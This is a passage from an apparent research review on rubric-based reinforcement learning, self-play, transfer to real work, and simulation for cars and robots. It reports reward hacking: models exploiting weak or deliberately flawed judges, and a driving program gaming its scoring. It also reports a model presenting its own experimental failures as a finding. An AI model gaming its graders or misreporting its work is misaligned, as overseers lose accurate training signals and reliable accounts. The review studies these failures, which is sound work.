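| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

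A rubric that a model wrote unaided added eight points, so spelling out what a model already knows about good answers helps. When given a good answer to work from, models also wrote rubrics about as well as people did. The judge can also be given more knowledge by letting it read source material that the model in training never sees, as Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues do in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*.

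### When the judge misapplies the rubric

In May 2026 another Scale AI team tested whether such gains would also appear when better judges did the grading. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

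Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit and calculated the share rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the model's new credit was undeserved. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

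An 83% agreement rate may not be good enough for training, because the judge's errors aren't random and so won't tend to cancel out. Training reinforces whatever the judge credits, so the same mistakes become more frequent.

Most of the mistakes were of three kinds, which the bicarbonate rubric can illustrate. A judge might credit an answer for applying the formula when the answer only states it. It might credit an answer for explaining why the dose should be small when the answer only recommends a small dose. Or it might accept a general remark about the risks of bicarbonate where the rubric requires a specific one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same, so a better judge seems to make fewer mistakes of every kind without eliminating any kind.

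Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known flaws in a judge to see whether a model would find them. One flaw was a bonus for answers that praised themselves. Ordinary rubric training raised a small Qwen model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The model exploited the planted flaw in six of eight set-ups, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally found a flaw sooner when the rewarded habit already tended to appear in good answers. In the other two set-ups, the habit may have been too rare for the model to discover.

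### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judges compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

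The judges also rated the answers on seven-point scales. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving out something undesirable. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) quotes a criterion that the answer should advise seeing a healthcare provider before taking any action. A model can satisfy it by adding the same sentence to every answer, without any reasoning about safety.

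Gunjal and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, rubric criteria about what to avoid, and found that removing them made no difference to the final score. They suspect that models are poor at predicting which mistakes matter, so the model-written criteria may have been too vague to help.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each experiment once and didn't test their explanation by changing the rubrics. The judges without a rubric were also models and may prefer shorter answers, though that preference alone wouldn't explain the extra false claims. The result also weakens HealthBench as evidence, since 76% of the weight in its rubrics rewards answers for including something. The trained model's HealthBench score kept rising even as the panel, judging without rubrics, found its answers worse overall.

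### Making rubrics harder to exploit

One remedy is to vary the rubric during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues removed a random selection of criteria at each step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked progress with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. Without dropout, Claude's score for a model trained on science questions peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising. With about half the criteria removed at each step, Claude's score peaked at 69.8% and fell to about 53%.

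Dropout therefore slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Since it barely raised the peak, a lab could get most of the benefit by stopping at step 200, but it would need a better judge to know when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They measured how much a model's answers change when it can read the rubric. With a weak judge, this difference stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, so a lab could use it to decide when to stop.

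Another approach uses exact checks wherever possible. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei trained a model on questions about images. For a criterion such as the time shown on a clock, a model extracts the time from the answer without seeing the correct time, and a program then compares them. A model judges only the criteria that no program can check. If an answer fails an essential criterion, its whole reward drops to zero. Under this rule, Answer B would get no reward because of its 780 mEq. Average scores on 15 tests were 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with ordinary RLVR. However, many of those tests involve counting or reading charts, so programs could check more of the criteria than they could in a negotiation.

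Better rubrics would help too. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing defects in rubrics before training starts. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a model use general principles to write new criteria for each pair of answers it compares. They refined those principles against about 2,000 comparisons that people had labelled, so human judgement still set the standard.

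### Judging is easier than producing

Many people can tell a good story from a bad one without being able to write either. If the same is true of a model, it could learn from its own judgements. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, measure the gap between judging and producing as

*V*<sub>*N*</sub> − *G*

where *G* is the average quality of one answer, and *V*<sub>*N*</sub> is the average quality of the answer the model picks as the best of *N* attempts. They had Qwen models write several stories from the same prompt and choose their favourites, and used GPT-5.2 to measure quality. The chosen stories were better than single attempts even when *N* was 2. The advantage grew with *N*, and it was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one.

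The training method uses this gap by keeping a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. For each prompt, the model in training writes eight stories, and the judge compares every pair on one criterion, such as plot. A story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats, so a story that beats five gets 0.71. Comparisons remain useful even when all the stories are good enough to get high marks, because some still beat others.

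Training on a single criterion helped for only about 100 steps. After that, stories kept improving on the criterion but got worse overall. The researchers therefore introduced a new criterion every 100 steps, giving it half the total weight and dividing the rest among the earlier ones. The 4-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1,000 steps, while ordinary rubric training levelled off within a few hundred.

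This study has the best human evidence of those discussed here. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. This strongly supports the idea that a model can improve at open-ended work without a better model to judge it. However, people still wrote the criteria. The trained model also won 40% of comparisons with the larger, original 8-billion-parameter model, up from 12% before training, so learning from its own judgements made up for only part of the difference in size.

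### Self-play without a verifier

Two 2026 systems also have models invent the tasks. *G-Zero* (2026), by Huang, Liu and colleagues, describes a method that uses no judge in training. A proposer writes a request, such as one for career advice, together with a hint. The other model, called the generator, answers once without the hint and once with it. The proposer's reward depends on how much less likely the first answer becomes once the generator has read the hint:

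δ = average over tokens of [log π(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *q*, *a*<sub><*t*</sub>) − log π(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *q*, *h*, *a*<sub><*t*</sub>)]

where *q* is the request, *h* the hint, and *a<sub>t</sub>* each token of the unaided answer. A hint that tells the generator nothing new leaves δ near zero. Penalties discourage long hints and repeated requests, since proposers tend to settle into a narrow range. The generator then trains to favour its hinted answers over its unaided ones, so that it eventually gives the better answer without help.

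Kleine Buening and colleagues made nearly the same calculation with a real user's complaint in place of the hint. Unlike a hint, which contains only what the proposer already knew, a complaint adds information about what the user wanted. A large δ shows that the hint changed the answer but not that it improved it, since a confident but wrong hint could also produce a large δ. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method works, but the proof assumes that hinted answers are usually better.

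The measured gains were small. After two rounds, the average of seven scores rose from 33.95% to 35.43% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77% to 43.90% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Programs checked six of the scores, which covered mathematics and following precise instructions. A large Qwen model judged the seventh, AlpacaEval, which was the only open-ended test. Llama's score on it rose from 24.12% to 27.86%, but Qwen3-8B-Base's fell from 8.94% to 8.47%. No people rated the answers. The evidence that practice on open-ended requests can improve checkable work is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves open-ended work.

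Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *J-Zero* that a fixed judge eventually holds a model back, because it can't distinguish between answers that are all too good for it to assess. Their system trains a challenger, a solver and a judge in turn. The challenger writes tasks on which the solver scores poorly, the solver learns to score better, and the judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how it was produced.

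In some pairs, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's, since only the solver trains to answer well. In others, the solver answers a task both directly and in parts. The challenger combines the parts, and the combined answer counts as better than the direct one. When Claude Opus 4.8 checked these labels, it agreed with the first kind 88% of the time at the start and about 66% later. It agreed with the second kind only 21% of the time in the first round, so most of those early labels were probably wrong, but agreement later reached 70% to 80%.

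After ten rounds, the results for Qwen3-4B-Base were:

| | Checkable tests | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

The other methods' scores are from their best rounds. Training the judge clearly helped. J-Zero was still improving when the experiment ended, while the version with a frozen judge levelled off after about three rounds. But the frozen judge alone accounts for about 60% of the gain on open-ended tests. That judge was an existing model of human preferences, so J-Zero still depends on human preference data, despite its name. Much of the improvement may be a kind of distillation, in which the solver learns standards that the judge had already learned. The open-ended tests also rely on model judges, which may share those standards.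 Human raters, like those who compared the stories, would have to judge the answers to show whether people would notice the improvement.

### Where a judge's standards come from

A judge can draw on a great deal of information that the model in training lacks, such as a physician's rubric, a reference answer or what a preference model learned in training. J-Zero suggests that a judge can also learn to recognise more careful work than it could at first. In each case, the judge applies or reasons from standards that people have already recorded.

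Recorded standards can be wrong. Until around 1990, many doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. A model judge trained on the textbooks of the time would have rewarded that advice, and a rubric by a leading paediatrician might have required it. Grading more answers would not have revealed the mistake. Doctors learned that the position was dangerous by comparing babies who had died suddenly with babies who hadn't. A model given records of these cases might have found the pattern sooner without being deployed, but somebody would have had to collect the records.

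## Do skills learned in practice environments carry over to real work?

A model can satisfy every verifier and judge in a lab and still disappoint the people it works for. Researchers call the issue transfer, meaning how far training on one thing improves performance on another. Suppose a model has practised making pivot tables in a clone of Excel. Three kinds of transfer would be useful:

- With transfer to new tasks of the same type, the model can make pivot tables from workbooks it has never seen.
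- With transfer to other domains, the practice also makes it better at something else, such as programming or explaining a tax rule.
- With transfer from simulation to the real setting, it can do the job for an accountant who asks for "the usual breakdown" and gets annoyed when it's wrong. (Robots have to cope with real physics as well.)

There is good evidence that skills learned in practice environments carry over to new tasks of the same type. The evidence is mixed for other domains and thin for real work. This is partly because few studies of real work test the effects of training, which requires training models in different ways and comparing them on the same work. Most studies evaluate only finished models, so they can show a gap between test scores and useful work, but not whether the practice environments caused it or whether more practice would close it.

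### New tasks of the same type

Most methods of training on checkable tasks improve a model's performance on tasks it has not practised. Khatri and colleagues measured progress on problems that their models had not seen in training. Wei and colleagues' model got better at fixing real software after practising on bugs it had planted itself. The forecasting model in *AlphaBet* trained on past events and then made better forecasts of later ones.

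In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, using a verifier that checked the final answers. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 similar problems, rose from 71.6% to 79.8%. The share of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 19.6%, while the share with sound reasoning but bad formatting fell from 1.8% to 0.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from better reasoning rather than better formatting.

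The model also improved on harder problems, though it still failed most of them. Its average score on the 2024 to 2026 AIME competitions rose from 7.7% to 14.3%.

### From mathematics to conversation

This study mainly aimed to test transfer between domains. Earlier comparisons had usually changed both the practice questions and the scoring method, so it was hard to tell which mattered. Yin and colleagues varied them separately. They took questions from competition mathematics, a collection covering many subjects (mostly scientific), or ordinary chat requests. Either a verifier checked the final answer, or a preference model scored the whole response without seeing the correct answer. A preference model learns from people's choices between answers to predict which answer people would prefer.

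Each run used 5,000 questions and the same training algorithm. HumanEval, in the table below, is a set of short programming problems.

| Practice questions | Scored by | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Preference model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
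| Many subjects | Preference model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Preference model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The mathematics and programming scores hardly depended on which questions were used for practice or how the answers were graded. Practising on chat requests helped almost as much on MATH500 as practising on mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the preference model may have learned something about correctness from the human choices it trained on.

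In conversation, however, the model that practised mathematics with a verifier ended up far behind the one that practised on chats. The mathematics practice did help a lot at first, since the untrained model was a very poor assistant. More checkable questions didn't help. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained from the same base model with a verifier and 46 times as many questions, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

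The improvement in programming after practice on mathematics may overstate how much skill transferred. When the researchers repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, its HumanEval score rose from 32.9% to 87.2%. Before training, this larger model had scored well below the smaller one, though it presumably knew at least as much about programming. It was probably failing to turn what it knew into usable answers, and almost any training in how to respond might have fixed that. Practice on only 1,000 chat requests also raised the smaller model's score to 83.5%, which looks more like bringing out an existing skill than teaching a new one. The mathematics result is therefore weak evidence that practice in one domain can teach skills in another that pretraining did not.

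The study has other limits. The models were small, gave single replies without long thinking, and didn't carry out tasks with many steps. A language model judged the conversations. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but also scored the model trained on chats higher than the one trained on mathematics (21.9 to 8.9).

A lab can train on both kinds of task instead of relying on transfer. Yin and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model first on mathematics with a verifier and then on chats with the preference model, and it scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 48.8 on AlpacaEval. The preference model was trained on human judgements, so this is evidence that good conversation needs human data, but not that it needs feedback from the model's own users.

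### Does each skill need its own practice?

Reed thinks models mostly get good at what they practise, and cites the environments labs buy as evidence. Mechanize, which sells them, says each one takes an engineer a week to build and targets a single failure observed in a leading model. Reed argues that if practice carried over widely, labs wouldn't need to work in such small steps and would have done more to demonstrate the wider benefits. Reed also notes that Claude can write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion without being very good at playing it.

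But labs could have good reason to buy these environments even if transfer were substantial. Once general training yields little further improvement, the cheapest way to improve a model may be to work on its remaining weaknesses one at a time. Some weaknesses also disappear quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models took six months to go from struggling with the deck-building video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Outsiders can't tell whether the models had practised on this game or similar ones, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the skill carried over from other tasks.

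Progress is somewhat uneven between domains. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. These scores are for finished models, so they can't separate the effect of practice in each subject from that of general ability.

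All this concerns trained models. A better learning algorithm developed in a lab might be useful in many domains even if the models trained in that lab were not.

### Simulated customers make the job easier

Many jobs involve dealing with people, so developers often have a language model play the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how realistic these simulated users are on τ-bench, where an AI agent helps airline or shop customers while following company policy. For 165 tasks, they compared 31 simulated users with 451 people recruited to play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so the comparison isolates the effect of the customer.

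For each habit, such as sending very short messages, the researchers compared how often it occurred in the simulated users (*M*) and in people (*H*):

similarity = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

If the rates are the same, the similarity is 100. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns but 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a similarity of about 7. The researchers averaged these figures within four areas of behaviour. Two more scores measure how closely the simulated users matched people in their ratings of the agent and in how often the agent succeeded with them. The overall score is the average of all six.

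DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulated user. The scores for people are below 100 because they come from comparing three groups of participants with one another.

| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Sharing information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Asking and clarifying | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reacting to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
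| Overall | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Simulated users tended to volunteer too much information. A person might begin by asking for help with "a return under Sarah", while a simulated user might give a full name, email address, order number and date at once. Simulated users were also too polite, and when something went wrong they often suggested another approach instead of complaining. An agent dealing with such users rarely has to work out what information is missing or handle someone who is losing patience.

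GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models that played users made the tasks easier than people did. The four models trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour made the tasks harder, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role-playing instructions, not to greater realism.

Using more capable models may not solve the problem. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, a model's general ability didn't reliably predict how realistically it played a customer. In a small test, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had studied. Some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

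The automatic score was also a poor guide to what customers thought. τ-bench passes an agent if the company's database ends up in the expected state. Participants considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers can be wrong because they can't see the database and may not realise that the agent has changed the wrong booking. But their ratings of qualities such as efficiency were almost the same for passes and failures, so training an agent only on this score would do little to reward those qualities.

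The participants were playing a role, and real customers with their own money at stake may behave differently again. The study also evaluates only an existing agent, so it doesn't show that an agent trained with unrealistic customers will be worse with real ones.

### Practising with more difficult customers

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* does test training. To make simulated users more realistic, the researchers used a program to write their instructions, such as withholding an order number or answering only one question at a time. A language model repeatedly revised the program, and the researchers kept the versions that produced conversations closest to human ones in style and variety. For customer service, they used 495 human conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected as the comparison. In a blind test, people judged the improved users to be human 80.4% of the time, about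 as often as they did real people, compared with 46.5% for ordinary simulated users.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) trained two copies of the open model Gemma 4 to imitate successful customer service conversations. Both received the same amount of training, but one learned only from conversations with ordinary simulated users, while the other learned from a mix of ordinary and improved ones. Then 36 people had 239 chats with the two agents without knowing which was which. The agent trained on the mix completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other, and took unwanted actions less often (10.2% against 18.6%).

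This suggests that practice with synthetic people can improve work with real ones, but is far from conclusive. With roughly 120 chats per agent, a seven-point difference in success rate could easily be due to chance. The reduction in unwanted actions is somewhat more convincing. The set-up may also have favoured the second agent, because participants received the facts of their case a few at a time, and the improved simulated users also revealed information gradually. The live test didn't include an untrained copy of Gemma, so it can't show how much either kind of practice helped.

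The method can only be as realistic as the human conversations it draws on. For customer service, these came from hired participants, so a lab could collect them without releasing a model. It would be harder to hire people to act out a negotiation between two companies as realistically.

### From passing tests to professional standards

An agent that works well with people still has to produce work that a professional would accept. Reed argues that labs can raise benchmark scores without making models more useful, citing a finding from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). That blind review of AI-written code found that project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that the graders accepted. Reed calls the graders "AI auto-graders", but they were software tests.

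The changes covered 95 problems and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Maintainers reviewed them on GitHub much as they would any contribution. The review was more lenient than usual because METR told the maintainers that the code had passed tests and asked them not to penalise changes that lacked new tests.

Because the maintainers also turned down some human-written changes, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, the rate for human work. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, would get an adjusted score of 50%. The models' test scores were still, on average, 24 percentage points higher than these adjusted scores. The gap was about as large when METR counted every change that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, so a lack of final polish doesn't fully explain it.

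Tests can also reject good changes, but METR checked a small sample for this and found it in only one problem out of 27.

Reed's conclusion goes further than METR's data. Maintainers accepted many more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes than of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. Test scores may have risen about 10 percentage points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the difference shrank to about 4 points, well within the margin of error, when METR considered only models that led the field at release. Higher test scores did come with more accepted changes, though fewer than the scores suggested.

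The study also doesn't show that practising on tests caused the faults. METR evaluated finished models and gave them no chance to revise their work, which human programmers usually get. METR thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the problems.

### Doing Epoch AI's work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six newer models a broader test, made up of 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees' work. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

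The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. An automatic check would catch this mistake only if somebody had anticipated it.

In November, Epoch published another test of six models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models with similar benchmark scores can evidently differ a lot in how useful they are to a particular employer.

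On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would be a serious fault in a model that judged another model's training.

These are again evaluations of finished models, from a single research organisation. The selection of tasks also makes the results look worse than they otherwise would, because it excludes work that models can already do. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work.

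### Rapid gains in real use

AI performance on real work has been improving quickly. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt real freelance projects, such as architectural designs, animations and data analyses, and people compare the results with a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. The newer models also had better supporting software, so the increase doesn't come entirely from training.

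Programmers describe larger changes. Writers at the newsletter Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens trying it on practical tasks. They called it one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". They were giving an impression rather than a measurement, but it fits Epoch's results, in which models did best at coding and data analysis. Practice should also transfer most easily in coding, because coding is so easy to simulate.

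Companies with popular coding agents can learn from their users as well as from practice environments, so an improvement in real use could have come from either. Cursor's comparison on live customers comes closest to separating the two. Training on customers' reactions added only a little to what its Composer model had learned in simulation, so the model probably had most of its coding skill before then. Longer training on live use might have added more.

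## Do robots, cars and laboratories still need the physical world?

Composer could learn most of its coding in simulation because code runs there much as it does on a customer's computer. Traffic, metal brackets and proteins are harder to simulate. Developers can still do a lot of training in software, but eventually they have to test in the physical world whether the car stops, the robot keeps its grip or the protein binds.

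That means acting in the physical world, which produces deployment experience even without customers. A company can do this without broad deployment, for example by running ten robots in its own building for years without selling any.

### Two kinds of simulator

In a hand-built simulator, programmers write the rules for how things move, and those rules are never exactly right. If the friction between a tyre and a wet road is 0.5 but the simulator uses 0.7, a program that practises there will brake too late on the real road. A common remedy is to randomise the conditions, so that each practice run has a different vehicle weight, different sensor errors and a friction value between, say, 0.3 and 0.9. A program that copes with the whole range should also cope with the real value, though it may drive more cautiously than it needs to. Randomising doesn't help with anything the programmers left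 out, such as a mattress in the road.

A learned simulator is a neural network trained on past records to predict what will happen next. Nobody has to write the rules, but its predictions are reliable only in situations similar to the recorded ones.

EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, learns a simulator while playing old video games. One network condenses the screen into a list of numbers, the state *s*. Another, *G*, predicts the next state from the current one and a possible action *a*:

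*ŝ*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *G*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*)

The program also predicts how many points the action will earn. It can then search ahead as AlphaZero does, but using predicted states instead of exact rules. It can simulate many continuations from one moment of real play, so it needs much less real play.

After two hours of play per game, EfficientZero's median score was 109% of a human player's, and its mean was 194%. DQN, an earlier program with no learned simulator, reached similar scores with 500 times as much data, or about 40 days of play. Much of EfficientZero's improvement on its predecessor, MuZero, came from better use of each screen. MuZero corrected its simulator using only a few numbers, such as the points scored. EfficientZero also compared each predicted state with the state it computed from the real next screen, which gave it hundreds of numbers to learn from.

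Long imagined sequences are still a problem, because every prediction starts from the previous one. If an error grows by 10% per step, a 1-millimetre error in a ball's position becomes 2.6 millimetres after ten steps and 117 after 50. EfficientZero limits the effect of these errors by predicting the total reward over a stretch of play instead of adding up separate guesses for each step. In the game Pong, for example, it is hard to predict exactly when a ball will pass a motionless paddle, but easy to predict that the player will soon lose the point.

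A program that learns entirely from imagined play can also exploit its simulator's mistakes, much as a language model exploits a weak judge. Fresh real play exposes those mistakes. In these experiments, though, the "real" play was also software, either a video game or a simulated robot. EfficientZero shows how to learn from less experience, but it doesn't show that the method works on physical machines, which can wear out or hurt people.

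### Driving without a road

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes a driving program trained by self-play in a hand-built simulator, without any recordings of human drivers. The simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One network of 6 million parameters controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian.

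The program earns rewards for reaching its destination, avoiding collisions and keeping to its lane, and loses them for running red lights or braking sharply. Each road user gets a different random mix of these rewards, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. A driver can see the position and speed of nearby vehicles but not their mix of rewards, so it has to learn to allow for bad driving. The simulator also stretches and flips its eight maps and adds errors to what drivers see.

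Most driving is uneventful and teaches the program little, like a problem on which all eight rollouts pass, so the researchers discarded up to 80% of the moments. A full run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics chips. The run cost less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 in total.

The finished program beat the best specialised programs on three driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged that it could have avoided only five of these. In the others, either another vehicle caused an unavoidable collision, such as by swerving into the car, or the car was already in a collision when the scenario began, typically with a pedestrian.

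These tests are easier than they may sound. The nuPlan and Waymax scenarios come from recorded traffic but last only 8 to 14 seconds, and a simple program controls the other cars. In Waymax those cars follow the paths human drivers took, but no person reacts to the tested car. Both benchmarks also give the driving program being tested a list of nearby objects, so it doesn't have to recognise a cyclist in a camera image.

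Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report that their program went 17.5 simulated years, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The comparison is unfair because, for this test, the researchers reduced the random errors and made every driver a copy of the same program, set to prioritise safety. DORA, the Diplomacy agent, also did well among copies of itself.

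Later work suggests that human habits matter here too. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that pure self-play can produce conventions that work well but are incompatible with human drivers. The researchers kept self-play and added a reward for staying close to human driving, using 30 minutes of demonstrations. Comparable imitation methods use 2,500 times as much, or about 1,250 hours. The resulting program coordinated with recorded human drivers it had not trained on. *SPACeR* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which a large model of human driving supplies the reward. As with Diplodocus, the data had to come from people, but collecting it did not require deploying the program.

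*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports on an attempt to prepare a self-play program for real streets in Tartu, Estonia. The program did worse than Apple's on CARLA and Waymax. It ignored stop signs, exploited the scoring at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate, though it negotiated junctions without collisions in specially constructed tests. The researchers name scale, reward design and limited visibility as the main obstacles to using it in traffic.

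Driving from camera images is the next step. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a simulator fast enough to train programs directly on images, and notes that self-play also creates many dangerous encounters that are extremely rare in recordings of human driving. This is an advantage over road data, since nobody would stage thousands of near-collisions. But the simulated images have to resemble what a camera sees in rain or low sun. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest learning the part of the simulator that produces the images from recordings.

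### What roads are still for

Recordings from real roads can also be used to check a simulation instead of to train a driver. The traffic in Waymax, Waymo's simulator, was recorded by instrumented vehicles in several US cities. Waymo also runs a challenge that scores simulated drivers on how closely they resemble recorded ones. Apple's program scored 0.62, ahead of several programs that had learned by predicting recorded human driving. Each new city or type of junction may need its own recordings before anyone can trust the check.

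The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the history of self-driving cars is a reason not to expect rapid progress in the physical world. According to Transformer's account of their argument, developers followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours, because safety and practical limits slowed each round of learning.

To show with 95% confidence that its car crashes no more often than the American average, a company would need to drive about 2.5 million kilometres without a police-reported crash. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 300 kilometres a day, would take 83 days. Gigaflow simulates the same distance in 21 minutes. Showing that the car is ten times safer than average would take the fleet more than two years, and a major change to the software could mean starting again.

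Apple's result weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about practice, since a program can now rehearse most manoeuvres in days, but not their argument about testing. Simulated driving can't establish a real crash rate unless the simulation contains the things that cause real crashes. GM's *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* describes how the company combines large-scale simulation with reinforcement learning, and names rare, unexpected situations as the main remaining challenge for full autonomy.

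### Robots: simulation, video and hours of work

A driving simulator mostly has to get positions and speeds right. A simulated hand closing on a rubber seal has to get pressure, friction and bending right, and a small error can be the difference between holding the seal and dropping it. Robot developers can draw on three kinds of practice data:

| Source | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
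| Simulation | Millions of cheap attempts | Accurate contact, especially with soft or wet materials |
| Video of people | A huge variety of objects and tasks | Forces, and the commands a robot's own motors need |
| Real robot work | Forces, slips and motor commands from the actual machine | Speed, since a robot collects one hour of data per hour |

Ten thousand robots would have to work around the clock for almost a year to match the 9,500 years of experience in Apple's driving run. Someone would also have to put the objects back after each attempt.

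Google DeepMind combines simulation with physical data. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's new robot model, which uses camera images and a written or spoken instruction to control a robot's movements. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that the company describes Gemini 4 Argon, its general-purpose model, as a simulation engine that sped up development. Google also said that robotics needs substantial physical data and that simulation can help meet this need.

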